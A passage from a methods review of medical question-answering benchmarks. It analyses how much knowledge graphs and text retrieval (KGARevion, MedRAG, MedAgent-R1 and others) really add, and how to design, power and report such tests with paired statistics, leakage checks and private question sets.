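Here *k* is the share of questions for which the model already has the deciding fact, *r* is the chance that augmentation supplies a missing fact, and *g* is the guessing rate. The last term is the harm, where *h* is the chance that the added material turns a right answer into a wrong one.

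On questions with four options, a system that supplies a missing fact 30% of the time and spoils 2% of good answers would add 0.5 points for a model that has the deciding fact for 90% of the questions, and 15 points for a model that has it for 30%. Once *k*, the share of questions for which the model has the deciding fact, passes about 0.92, the system would lower the score. That corresponds to a model scoring about 94% without the system. The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests already scored 94.7% on MedQA.

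The product (1 − *k*) × (1 − *g*) is the headroom, so the formula is *r* times the headroom, minus the harm. Dividing a measured gain by the headroom gives the net share of errors that the system corrected. This share is a fairer basis than the gain in points for comparing question sets of different difficulty.

The formula also shows why a small gain is not evidence of leakage. Suppose models A and B both score 85% on a four-option set. Model A has the deciding fact for 80% of the questions. Model B has it for 60% and has memorised the answers to another 20%. The system above adds 2.9 points for either model. On new questions of the same kind, model B's score would fall to 70% and its gain would rise to 7.8 points, while model A's score and gain would stay the same. But if the new questions also required more obscure facts, model A's gain would rise too, even without any leakage on the old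 set.

A model can have every relevant fact and still reason badly, and no source can correct an "error" that comes from a wrong answer key. Both problems lower *r*, and both are more common in question sets that researchers built from questions that models had missed.

### How KGARevion uses its graph

Su and colleagues built KGARevion around a language model that works through each question in four steps:

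1. **Generate.** The model picks out the medical terms in the stem. For each answer option, it then writes one to three triples that might connect the option with those terms. It treats the options separately so that a familiar one does not get more attention than the rest. For yes/no questions, it uses the stem alone.
2. **Review.** A copy of the model that Su and colleagues trained on PrimeKG judges each triple true or false. The system drops a false triple only if both of its entities are in the graph. If either is missing, it keeps the triple, because the graph may be incomplete.
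3. **Revise.** The model changes one of the entities in a rejected triple and sends the new version back to Review. This can go on for a fixed number of rounds, and the paper tries one, two and three.
4. **Answer.** The model answers the question with the surviving triples in front of it.

In the paper's example, Review rejects a triple that says the gene HSPA1A interacts with the gene DHDDS, and Revise replaces HSPA1A with HSPA1B.

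During Review, the model judges a triple using what it learned from PrimeKG in training and lists of numbers that represent each entity's position in the graph. Because it does not search the graph for the triple, it can judge one that is missing from PrimeKG, but it can also be wrong about one that is there.

### Where the headline gains come from

Su and colleagues report that KGARevion raised accuracy by 5.2 points on established question sets and by 10.4 points on MedDDx. The measured benefit of the graph doubled on MedDDx, which looks like good support for testing on questions with similar answer options.

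The established sets are MedQA, PubMedQA\*, MMLU-Med (the medical subjects of MMLU) and BioASQ (yes/no questions about biomedical research). The team ran KGARevion with Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared it each time with the best competing system. Averaging the published gains over both models reproduces the headline figures and shows where the doubling comes from.

| Average gain in points | Options visible | Options hidden at first | Both |
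|---|---|---|---|
| Four established sets | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| MedDDx | 5.0 | 15.9 | 10.4 |

The gain was almost the same on both kinds of question when the options were visible. The difference appeared in the test that hid the options at first.

The average gain on the established benchmarks in that test is low partly because they include PubMedQA\* and BioASQ. The answer options in those two sets are only "yes", "no" or "maybe", so hiding them hardly changes the task. The average gain there was about two points, compared with 9.3 on MMLU-Med and MedQA.

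Most of the remaining difference in gains comes from how much room the base model has to improve. The next table compares KGARevion with the same base model alone, using whichever of the paper's two prompts worked better for that model. It also includes results on AfriMed-QA, the newer set of African questions, which the paper reports only in multiple-choice format.

| Questions | Accuracy without the graph | Gain in points | Net share of errors corrected |
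|---|---|---|---|
| Established sets, options visible | 63% | 5.1 | 14% |
| MedDDx, options visible | 38% | 7.6 | 12% |
| AfriMed-QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 5.2 | 12% |
| AfriMed-QA, GPT-4-Turbo | 65% | 4.6 | 13% |
| MMLU-Med and MedQA, options hidden | 58% | 9.3 | 22% |
| MedDDx, options hidden | 32% | 15.9 | 23% |

Within each format, KGARevion corrected about the same share of the base models' errors on every group of questions. It gained more points on MedDDx because the base models got more of those questions wrong. Neither the newness of AfriMed-QA nor the similar answer options in MedDDx seems to have changed that share.

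These shares are averages over results that vary widely. With Llama 3, the system corrected 20% of the errors on BioASQ but only 1% on PubMedQA\*. The reported gains are also somewhat inflated, because Su and colleagues chose the best number of revision rounds for each question set after seeing the test results. With one round on every set, the multiple-choice gains over the same base model would be 4.0 points on the established sets and 5.9 on MedDDx.

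Across all seven sets, GPT-4-Turbo gained about two points from KGARevion, while the two Llama models gained six and seven. The formula predicts a smaller gain for a stronger model, which already has more of the facts. Memorising more of the questions would also reduce GPT-4-Turbo's gain.

### How much of the gain comes from the graph

Su and colleagues also tested KGARevion without the Review step. Review is the only step that uses the graph, so this test shows how well the language model answers questions using triples it writes itself.

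With the answer options hidden, the version without the knowledge graph gained 8.5 points over the base models on MedDDx, more than half of the full system's 15.9. For Llama 3.1, it gained 12.7 of the full system's 15.3 points, so most of that model's gain came from writing down possible connections, or triples, before answering. It is unclear whether the model wrote those triples from the question stem alone, because the paper describes a stem-only procedure for yes/no questions but does not say whether it applied to MedDDx with hidden options. If the triples still came from the options, the comparison with the base models was unfair.

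With the options visible, writing triples without checking them lowered accuracy on MedDDx to 6.5 points below that of the base models. Adding the Review and Revise steps raised it by 14 points, for a net gain of 7.6. On the established sets, these two steps added 6 points.

The graph-based steps mattered in the multiple-choice test, but much of what they did was remove bad triples that the system itself had introduced. The experiments also do not show that the reviewer needs correct facts. A reviewer trained on a scrambled copy of the graph might still help by discarding some triples and giving the model another attempt. If it helped just as much, the gain would not be evidence that medical knowledge helps.

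Comparisons with the paper's other augmented systems are harder to interpret because those systems use different base models. MedRAG, which retrieves text, ran on Llama 2 70B, and KG-Rank, which uses a knowledge graph, ran on Llama 2 13B. Llama 2 is much weaker than Llama 3, so KGARevion's lead over both systems could come from its base model.

### When the questions come from the same graph

A further complication is that MedDDx's questions draw on PrimeKG, the same graph the reviewer was trained on. *STaRK* explains how its team turned the graph into questions.

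The process starts with one of 28 templates, such as a drug that targets genes in a given part of the body. A program fills in the body part and retrieves every entity in the graph that fits the template. It picks one of these as the answer, and a language model adds details from text about that entity. Two language models then write the question, and other models check whether any of the remaining candidates would also be correct. The correct answer to each of these questions satisfies a relation in PrimeKG.

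KGARevion is well suited to such questions. The MedDDx question about the pericardium and the thalamus depends on where a gene is active, and the Generate prompt lists "expression present" and "expression absent" among the relations for the model to use. Su and colleagues also trained the reviewer on 80% of PrimeKG. If they chose that 80% at random, both relations needed for a two-relation question would have been in the training data about 64% of the time.

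This overlap is like an open-book exam whose questions were written from the book. It differs from leakage in the usual sense because the questions themselves need not be in anyone's training data. The overlap raises *r*. In the earlier example with *k* at 0.3, doubling *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the gain from 15 points to 31, even though the system would be no better at answering questions from a clinic. Errors in the graph would also raise the system's score, since the reviewer and the answer key would share them.

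The results are only weak evidence that this happened. With the options visible, KGARevion did not correct a larger share of errors on MedDDx than on AfriMed-QA, whose questions came from clinical contributors. The graph-based steps alone corrected about 20% of the errors left after Generate on MedDDx, compared with 16% on the established sets. Overlap would produce a difference in this direction, but MedDDx also differs from those sets in many other ways.

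Two results are evidence against overlap as the main explanation. Su and colleagues replaced PrimeKG with a smaller graph, OGB-biokg, and average accuracy across all the question sets remained high. Zhang and colleagues, whose graph came from PubMed abstracts, report their largest gains on MedDDx-Expert. Neither result is conclusive, because different biomedical sources record many of the same facts. A more direct test would compare KGARevion's gain on questions whose supporting triples were in the reviewer's training data with its gain on questions whose triples were left out.

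### Facts that no model has learned

In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) controlled *k* directly by inventing facts. They tested the same system on MedQA and on questions about fictional drugs and diseases. Both researchers give addresses at samyama.ai and tested the samyama-graph software, so they have an interest in showing that graphs are useful with data that models have not seen.

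They tried two ways of using PrimeKG on MedQA. The simpler one finds entities related to the question and gives the model their immediate neighbours in the graph. In the other, GPT-4.1 writes database queries, corrects them if they fail, and passes the results to the model that answers. The table shows the accuracy of the four models in per cent.

| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, simple lookup | MedQA, written queries | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, written queries |
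|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 |

MedQA scores rose or fell by at most 3.4 points. On the invented facts, every model went from guessing to near-perfect scores, a gain of 75 to 79 points.

That gain is about the largest possible on a four-option test. The model has learned none of the facts, so *k* is 0, and the team wrote the questions so that the graph contained every answer, which puts *r* close to 1. The formula gives 75 points. The experiment shows that the system can find a fact and that the models will use it, but not how large the gain would be on a hospital's own data, where the questions would be messier and the graph would have gaps.

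A second experiment put 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones into one graph. All four models answered every textbook question correctly with or without the graph. On the invented facts, they scored 22% to 32% without the graph and 100% with it. A short program with no language model also scored 100% on both sets of questions, which confirms that these were lookup questions.

The gain did not depend on having a graph either. In another test, the answers to 80 questions about invented facts were available only in written documents. A model scored 100% when it was given the relevant passage, and also when the facts were first extracted into a graph. The graph's advantage was that it needed 40 calls to a language model instead of 80.

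#### Why MedQA showed no gain

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only with facts outside a model's training data, and that the facts in PrimeKG are already in the models. This explanation fits the GPT-5.2 results well but is less convincing for GPT-4.1 nano, which got 29% of the MedQA questions wrong. If the graph had supplied the missing fact for even a third of those questions, GPT-4.1 nano's score should have risen by several points.

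A better explanation for the weaker models may be that *r* was low. PrimeKG records which drugs treat a disease and which genes are associated with it. A MedQA question may instead be about what a doctor should do next for a particular patient, and a list of triples seldom answers that. The written queries returned something for 82% of the questions, but a correct fact does not always determine the answer. If this is right, a different source might have helped the same models.

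Zhang and colleagues' results are also evidence that public graphs can help. With their PubMed graph, all five models they tested improved on all seven question sets. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, rose from 59.9% to 68.3% on MedQA. An older graph, SemMedDB, also helped, but less. The method was close to Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's simple lookup, except that the model ranked the triples and kept the best five. The studies differ in their graphs, models and ranking, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used samples of only 150 to 200 questions, so they could have missed a real gain of a few points.

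#### New drugs with informative names

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also tested the models on real facts that most of them could not have learned. They took 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026 and asked which one treats a given condition, with other recent drugs as the wrong options. Without the graph, the models answered about 84% of the questions correctly.

The models did this largely by reading the drugs' names. Drug names follow an international system in which the ending often indicates the class, so *-penem* points to an antibiotic and *-trelvir* to an antiviral for COVID-19. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer whose use can't be inferred from its name. The models answered that question correctly in one of 12 attempts, while the graph supplied the answer.

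A question can therefore depend on a new fact and still be easy for a model that never learned it. In the formula, the guessing rate for these questions is about 0.84 rather than 0.25, so even a perfect source could add only about 16 points. Researchers who use recent approvals to test augmentation need to measure the model's accuracy without it, because a recent approval date alone doesn't establish that the model can't answer the question.

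### Text retrieval

Most medical augmentation uses text rather than graphs, and its results also depend on how well the sources match the questions. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) reviews earlier work, including MIRAGE, a 2024 benchmark that compared retrieval methods across several medical question sets. MIRAGE showed that retrieval can raise accuracy, and Buskila notes that the reported gains tend to be larger when the text collection closely matches the source of the questions.

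On PubMedQA\*, a search system that covers PubMed can find the missing abstract, including the conclusion that answers the question. A large gain there shows that the search works, but is weak evidence of how much retrieval would help with a patient case that no article describes.

#### What the search finds

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to *r*. For each of 200 questions, half from real patients and half from MedBullets, a search system retrieved 16 passages from sources such as PubMed, clinical guidelines and textbooks. Eighteen medical experts checked whether those passages supported the points that a correct answer must contain.

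The passages covered only 26% of those points for the MedBullets questions, compared with 40% for the patients' own questions. For 37% of the MedBullets questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The team thinks the long case descriptions in exam questions lead the search to irrelevant passages, because many of the details have little to do with the answer.

The models also made poor use of what the search found. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages and Llama 3.1 8B just over a quarter. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

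Irrelevant text made both models' answers worse, particularly those of the smaller model, Llama. When the search had found nothing to support a necessary point, Llama's answers included that point 44.8% of the time, down from 51.3% without retrieval. GPT-4o's rate fell from 64.2% to 62.1%. On the full MedBullets set, which is newer, standard retrieval lowered Llama's accuracy from 49.4% to 45.8% and GPT-4o's from 71.1% to 70.5%.

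The team then tried an improved system that removes passages a trained filter classifies as irrelevant and searches again using the model's first answer as the query. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in per cent with up to 32 passages.

| Question set | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Improved retrieval | Net share of errors corrected by improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 63.6 | 74.0 | 21% |
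| MMLU | 73.8 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 24% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 64.2 | 63.1 | 3% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 25% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 9% |

Standard retrieval lowers scores on MedQA but raises them by nine points on MedMCQA. MedMCQA's short, single-fact questions suit a search system.

The improved system corrected less than half as large a share of the errors on MedXpertQA, the hardest set, as on MedQA. It still gained more points on MedXpertQA (8.2, compared with 6.8) because that set had far more errors to correct. The larger gain therefore doesn't mean that the system helps more with difficult questions. Many of the MedXpertQA errors probably came from failures of reasoning that no passage could correct.

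GPT-4o scored 92.2% on MedQA without retrieval, and standard retrieval lowered that score regardless of the number of passages. The improved system did not raise it either, although it added up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and up to 6.6 on MedXpertQA. Researchers can therefore no longer use MedQA to judge whether retrieval helps a model this strong.

#### Small totals that hide large changes

A model with much room to improve may also gain nothing from retrieval. Buskila found no gain on the whole MedQA test set for two small models, the general model Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a version trained on medical material. The retrieved passages came from the explanations that accompany MedMCQA's training questions. Buskila left out the questions and options to avoid giving away answers.

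Retrieval raised Gemma's accuracy from 46.4% to 47.3% and lowered MedGemma's from 53.3% to 51.4%, but neither change was statistically significant. Medical training made a much bigger difference. Without retrieval, MedGemma scored 6.8 points higher than Gemma.

Retrieval changed whether each model's answer was correct on more than a fifth of the questions, but the totals changed little because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. With retrieval, Gemma got 156 questions right that it had previously missed, and missed 145 that it had previously got right. For MedGemma, the figures were 124 and 148.

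These figures are not direct measurements of *r* and *h*, because small models guess often and any change to the prompt can turn one guess into another. Repeating the same prompt produced the same answer about 99% of the time, so random variation between runs did not cause the changes. But irrelevant passages of the same length might have changed nearly as many answers, and the study did not test that. The results do show that a gain near zero doesn't have to mean the model already knew the facts.

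The room for improvement depends on how researchers run the model. Buskila used compressed versions of the models and asked them for only the answer letter, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 85.5% for a MedGemma 4B model on the same test. Retrieval has far more errors to correct when the model scores 53% without it than when the model scores 85%, even on identical questions.

#### Gains over a weak baseline

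Some papers report gains over standard retrieval but not over the model alone. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (Byeolhee Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a search method that looks for text supporting the likely answer and avoids text about the most tempting wrong one. With Qwen2.5 7B, the method beat standard retrieval by 0.6 points on MMLU-Med, 9.5 on MedQA and 15.1 on BioASQ.

The main comparison doesn't include the models without retrieval, so it can't show whether any of the methods helped. There is reason to doubt that they helped Llama 3 8B. That model scored 41.8% on BioASQ with standard retrieval, worse than guessing on yes/no questions, and 63.1% with the new method. Su and colleagues measured 65.4% for the same model without retrieval. Their no-retrieval scores were also higher than the new method's on MMLU-Med and MedQA. The prompts differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable,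 but most of the 21-point gain on BioASQ could come from reversing a drop that standard retrieval caused.

### Comparing finished products

Doctors use retrieval mostly through commercial tools, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared these two tools with general-purpose models, and a later version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing exam questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The general models also did better on HealthBench, which grades written answers against criteria set by physicians, and on real questions from clinicians.

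These results don't measure what retrieval adds, because the products differ in many other ways. Measuring that would require running one model with and without its sources. The exam questions also leave almost no room for specialist tools to improve scores, since a model can score 97% without them. In the article's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer thought that flaws in the first submission's design and evaluation undermined its conclusions.

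The scoring scheme can change results even within one benchmark. The article reports a HealthBench score of 88.0% for GPT. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tried to reproduce it, GPT-5.2 scored about 46% on the full benchmark, where the dataset's ideal answers scored about 47%. On an easier version that uses only criteria physicians broadly agree on, GPT-5.2 scored 90.9%. They concluded that the published figure must come from the easier version.

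In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), by contrast, experts rated answers to questions that had come up during patient care. In its secondary analyses, OpenEvidence did better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy, usefulness, completeness and source quality. One of those analyses included only raters who already used OpenEvidence, and they may have preferred its familiar style. Questions from practice may also depend more on recent evidence than exam questions do, which would make retrieval more useful. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Vishwanath and colleagues also used real clinical questions and found that the general models did better.

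## How to plan and report a test of reasoning or augmentation

Many published comparisons are hard to interpret because the two scores differ in more than one respect. A researcher can avoid much of this by planning the test in the following order:

1. State the claim, and the result that would count against it.
2. Choose question sets that differ in one property.
3. Work out how many questions the comparison needs.
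4. Choose prompts and settings on separate questions.
5. Run the same base model with and without the added source.
6. Compare the two sets of answers question by question.
7. Publish the result for every question.

The first step matters because a single score can't test all three of the usual claims.

| Claim | What to compare | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the medicine | Original questions and rewordings with the same facts and answer | Accuracy falls on the rewordings |
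| The model reasons from the case | Original cases and cases with a finding changed so that another option is right | The model keeps giving the original answer |
| A source adds useful knowledge | The same model with the source, without it, and with irrelevant text of the same length | The irrelevant text helps as much |

### Changing one property at a time

Replacing MedQA with MedDDx changes the subject matter, the length of the questions, where they come from and how similar the options are. If a knowledge graph then helps more, any of these could be the reason. Cleaner comparisons are possible for each property:

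- For date, use questions from the same exam written before and after the training cutoff.
- For wording, use the same questions before and after a clinician rewords them.
- For facts, use new questions on guidelines that have changed and on guidelines that have not.
- For closeness of options, keep the stem and the correct answer, and swap distant distractors for close ones.

Testing wording or closeness takes fewer questions than testing date or facts because each question appears in both forms. If a fifth of the questions are answered correctly in only one form, about 630 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy. Testing date or facts requires two separate groups of questions, with about 1,500 in each group for the same chance of detecting that difference at 60% accuracy.

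### Testing whether the source matters

A longer prompt or extra attempts can help by themselves, so irrelevant text of the same length is a useful control.

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran a version of this control. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to search guidelines, PubMed abstracts and a knowledge graph before answering. They rewarded one version for correct answers alone, and another for correct answers only if the evidence it cited supported its explanation. The first averaged 74.6% on four medical question sets and the second 75.1%, too close to tell them apart by score.

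The team then replaced the retrieved evidence with material retrieved for other questions. The first version lost 5.2 points and the second lost 16.6, so the first had evidently been answering mostly from its stored knowledge. The scores with the correct evidence are identical to the averages on the full question sets, so they may not come from the same 800 questions as the other scores, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two drops.

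Neither loss measures how much retrieval helps, because a model trained to search for evidence and rely on it may do worse with bad evidence than it would have without that training. The researcher still needs the base model's score without retrieval, using the best available prompt.

### Why repeated runs understate the uncertainty

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set that could have been asked. For accuracy *p* on *N* questions, the standard error is then

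standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

At 40% accuracy on the 245 questions of MedDDx-Expert, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about six points either way. But Su and colleagues report standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 points over three runs of the full KGARevion system on the same questions.

The two figures measure different things. All three runs used the same 245 questions, so the spread between them shows only how much the system's answers vary from run to run. The standard error also covers how much the score would change with a different 245 questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, and adds them:

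total variance = data variance + prediction variance

A model that always gives the same answers has no spread in its scores across runs, but its score on 245 questions is still an uncertain estimate of its ability. The interval for KGARevion would narrow with more questions but barely with more runs.

Repeated runs are more useful when a model's answers vary a lot. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5.

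Related questions also carry less information than independent ones. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage could triple the standard error. *LiveClin* includes several questions about each case, so it should treat cases, not questions, as independent when calculating uncertainty. Nananukul and Kejriwal found ten pairs of questions with identical stems in MedBullets, too few to matter much.

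### Testing paired answers

When two systems answer the same questions, those that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the rest. If the new system gains *b* questions and loses *c*, then

*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

A value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level.

With Llama 3.1, KGARevion's published lead over the best competing system was 5.6 points on MedDDx-Expert and 5.7 on MedQA. The paper gives only total accuracy, so the counts below are illustrative and assume that the two systems differed on about a quarter of the questions in each set.

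| | MedDDx-Expert | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 245 | 1,273 |
| Gained | 37 | 192 |
| Lost | 23 | 120 |
| *z* | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 95% interval for the gain, in points | −0.4 to 11.9 | 3.0 to 8.4 |

The gains on MedQA and MedDDx-Expert are almost the same size, but the evidence is strong on MedQA and inconclusive on MedDDx-Expert. The difference between the two gains is even less certain, with an uncertainty of about seven points either way. Showing that a graph helps *more* on semantically difficult questions therefore requires a much larger set than showing only that it helps.

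The assumed rate of change is reasonable because Wang found across many benchmarks that the variance of the difference between two models is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 here. But similar systems can differ less. If only 36 outcomes had changed on MedDDx-Expert, with 25 gained and 11 lost, *z* would be 2.3 and the same net gain would be significant. Readers need the results for each question to tell which case applies.

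For small counts, an exact version of the test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which tests a Yiddish language model, describes it as calculating how often a fair coin would split the changed answers this unevenly. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts 1 from the difference between the counts before squaring it. With 37 answers gained and 23 lost, that correction reduces *z* from 1.8 to about 1.7.

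### How many questions are enough

Miller also gives a formula for planning. With one answer per question, it simplifies to

smallest detectable gain ≈ 2.8 × √(*d*/*N*)

where *d* is the share of questions whose outcome changes. "Detectable" here means an 80% chance of a significant result. The table gives the smallest detectable gain in points.

| Question set | Questions | 10% of outcomes change | 15% change | 25% change |
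|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedDDx-Expert | 245 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| MedBullets | 308 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| MedDDx, all levels | 1,769 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 2,450 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example with a three-point difference. That example corresponds to about 11% of outcomes changing. In Buskila's tests of small models, retrieval changed more than a fifth of outcomes. If 25% changed, detecting the same three-point gain would take about 2,200 questions.

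Most published gains from medical augmentation are between two and ten points. Tests on MedDDx-Expert and MedBullets can confirm only the larger ones, so it makes sense to use the full MedDDx set for the main test and treat results by difficulty level as secondary.

### Choosing settings on the test questions

KGARevion's published gains come from the number of revision rounds that scored highest on each test set. With Llama 3.1, the scores in per cent were:

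| Rounds of revision | MedDDx-Expert | Lead over best competitor | MedQA | Lead over best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9 | 1.8 | 61.8 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 34.2 | −4.9 | 61.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 44.7 | 5.6 | 62.0 | 5.7 |

The number of rounds hardly matters on MedQA. On MedDDx-Expert, it determines whether the system beats the baseline, and nobody could have predicted that two rounds would do worse than either one or three.

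Picking the best result overstates accuracy even if the settings are equally good, because the highest score is partly luck. If three equally good settings differed from one another on a quarter of the questions, the best score would exceed their shared true accuracy by an average of about 1.9 points on MedDDx-Expert and 0.8 on MedQA. This bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of questions, and an ordinary significance test does not correct for it.

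The remedy is to choose the setting using other questions, then run it once on the test set. MedQA has more than 11,000 questions outside its test set for this purpose. If a benchmark has no spare questions, the researcher can reserve some of the test questions for tuning or report the results for every setting.

Nananukul and Kejriwal were open about a similar problem when they tested whether models do better by voting. The best of the 495 possible groups of four models scored 89.4%, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. Nananukul and Kejriwal said they had chosen this group with hindsight and presented its score as an upper limit. A vote of all twelve models, which involved no such choice, scored 88.0%.

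### What a small change in the total can hide

Agha and Anwar (2026), in *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*, show why the results for each question matter. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, on medical material in five ways, then tested all six models on the 2,450 text questions of MedXpertQA. The original scored 43.8%.

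| Further training | Accuracy | Questions gained | Questions lost | Outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning examples, heavily weighted | 26.9% | 153 | 566 | 29.3% |
| Mostly long examples from the model's own correct answers | 41.7% | 165 | 216 | 15.6% |
| The same, with an even mix of long examples and clinical cases | 41.3% | 159 | 218 | 15.4% |
| The same as the second row, with a stronger training adjustment | 42.2% | 204 | 242 | 18.2% |
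| Short examples written by experts, normal weight | 41.7% | 160 | 211 | 15.1% |

Four versions scored within 2.4 points of the original, yet each changed the outcome on at least 15% of the questions. The version with the smallest drop in score changed the most outcomes, partly because 18% of its responses hit the length limit. Excluding questions where either model hit the limit, its rate of change fell to 14.5%, close to the others.

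Agha and Anwar trained each version only once, so some of the turnover may come from trivial differences in training, such as a new random order of the same examples. The study has no baseline for how many outcomes such differences would change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable control, which compares two samples from the same model to see how much difference appears when there is no real effect. Agha and Anwar also used early MedXpertQA results to design later versions, and say readers should therefore treat the *p*-values as descriptive.

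They checked the scoring unusually carefully. Only 12% of the worst version's responses contained the expected answer marker, so the program might have been misreading the rest. Without seeing the program's verdicts, one clinician read a sample of 50 responses that lacked the marker, and a second read 25 of them. Both agreed with the program every time. A check like this takes a few hours and would have helped show whether several implausibly low scores in other studies were scoring errors.

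#### Removing test questions from the training data

Before training, Agha and Anwar compared 30,058 candidate training examples with 16,303 questions from ten public medical test sets. They removed 4,015 examples (13.4%) whose question matched a test question exactly (188 cases) or shared a run of 13 words with one. Nearly all the removed examples came from two collections of worked exam answers.

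Some matches were probably stock phrases about a patient's history or examination, so 13.4% likely overstates the leakage. Still, a team that doesn't filter out matches could easily train on part of its own test. Agha and Anwar removed the matches before repeating examples from favoured sources, some of them eight times, so they didn't repeat any leaks they had detected. The filter couldn't remove any test questions Qwen had seen in earlier training, and Qwen was released after all three question sets in the study.

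#### What to publish

For each question, it is useful to record the identifier, the option chosen, the full response, any retrieved material and the exact model version. Agha and Anwar released their results question by question, as did Nananukul and Kejriwal. If copyright prevents a team from sharing the questions, identifiers are enough for others to rerun the paired tests or drop questions whose answer keys turn out to be wrong.

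### What 100 new questions can detect

Chen, Zhang and Cai also had physicians write 100 new questions on guideline changes from 2025. MedAgent-R1 answered 73.0% of them correctly, close to its benchmark average of 75.1%, and the team described this as "ruling out memorization-based inflation".

New questions are a good idea, but 100 are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% interval for 73 correct answers out of 100 runs from about 64% to 81%, so true accuracy on such questions could be 11 points below the benchmark average or a few points above it. A test of this size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if it is about 12 points or more. That is enough to rule out that a model memorised most of its answers, but exposure to the benchmark questions is more likely to add a few points to its score. Detecting a three-point drop would take about 1,600 new questions, even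 if the benchmark average were known exactly.

The interval above uses Wilson's method because the simpler formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow for small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, the simpler formula's "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*).

The comparison also assumes that the new questions are as hard as the old ones. MedAgent-R1's scores on the four benchmarks ranged from 67.9% to 81.0%, so their average is a rather arbitrary standard. Running the untrained base model on the same 100 questions would have helped show whether they were unusually easy or hard.

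A claim that there is *no* inflation needs a different kind of test. The researcher decides beforehand the largest drop that would not matter, say three points, and then checks whether the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses preset limits of this kind.

### Private questions, dated releases and screening

Individual researchers can seldom write thousands of new questions, so it may be better for benchmark developers to write them. Besides private questions and dated releases, Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend screening questions before publication.

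Private questions are the most useful if developers choose them at random from the same pool as the public ones. The two groups should then be equally hard, so a model that does clearly better on the public group has probably gained from exposure to those questions. With 1,000 questions in each group and accuracy near 80%, this comparison would detect a gap of about five percentage points.

The main drawback of keeping test questions secret is that outsiders cannot check the answer keys, and audits of public medical sets have found many doubtful answers. Developers could let a few independent clinicians inspect the private questions, then publish the questions and answers once the test no longer uses them. Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Withholding the answer keys limits what leaks, but the company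 could still work out many of the answers.

With dated releases, test questions don't have to stay secret permanently, but this approach costs more. *LiveClin*'s two updates a year would cost about $107,000. Splitting a fixed budget into frequent releases also leaves fewer questions in each. A release the size of MedBullets could not reliably detect a gain of less than five to eight points. Larger annual releases therefore seem better for testing augmentation, where small gains matter. Frequent releases are more useful for ranking models soon after they come out.

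Screening takes little effort but is the least convincing of the three. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest running their reconstruction task on new questions and rewriting any that several models can rebuild. A new question cannot have leaked before publication, so if models can rebuild one, either it is predictable or its writer reused an old question. Their own checks suggest that predictable questions are far more common, since most successful reconstructions needed only the answer options and textbook knowledge. Rewriting all such questions would remove many sound ones about common diseases and tilt the test towards unusual cases.

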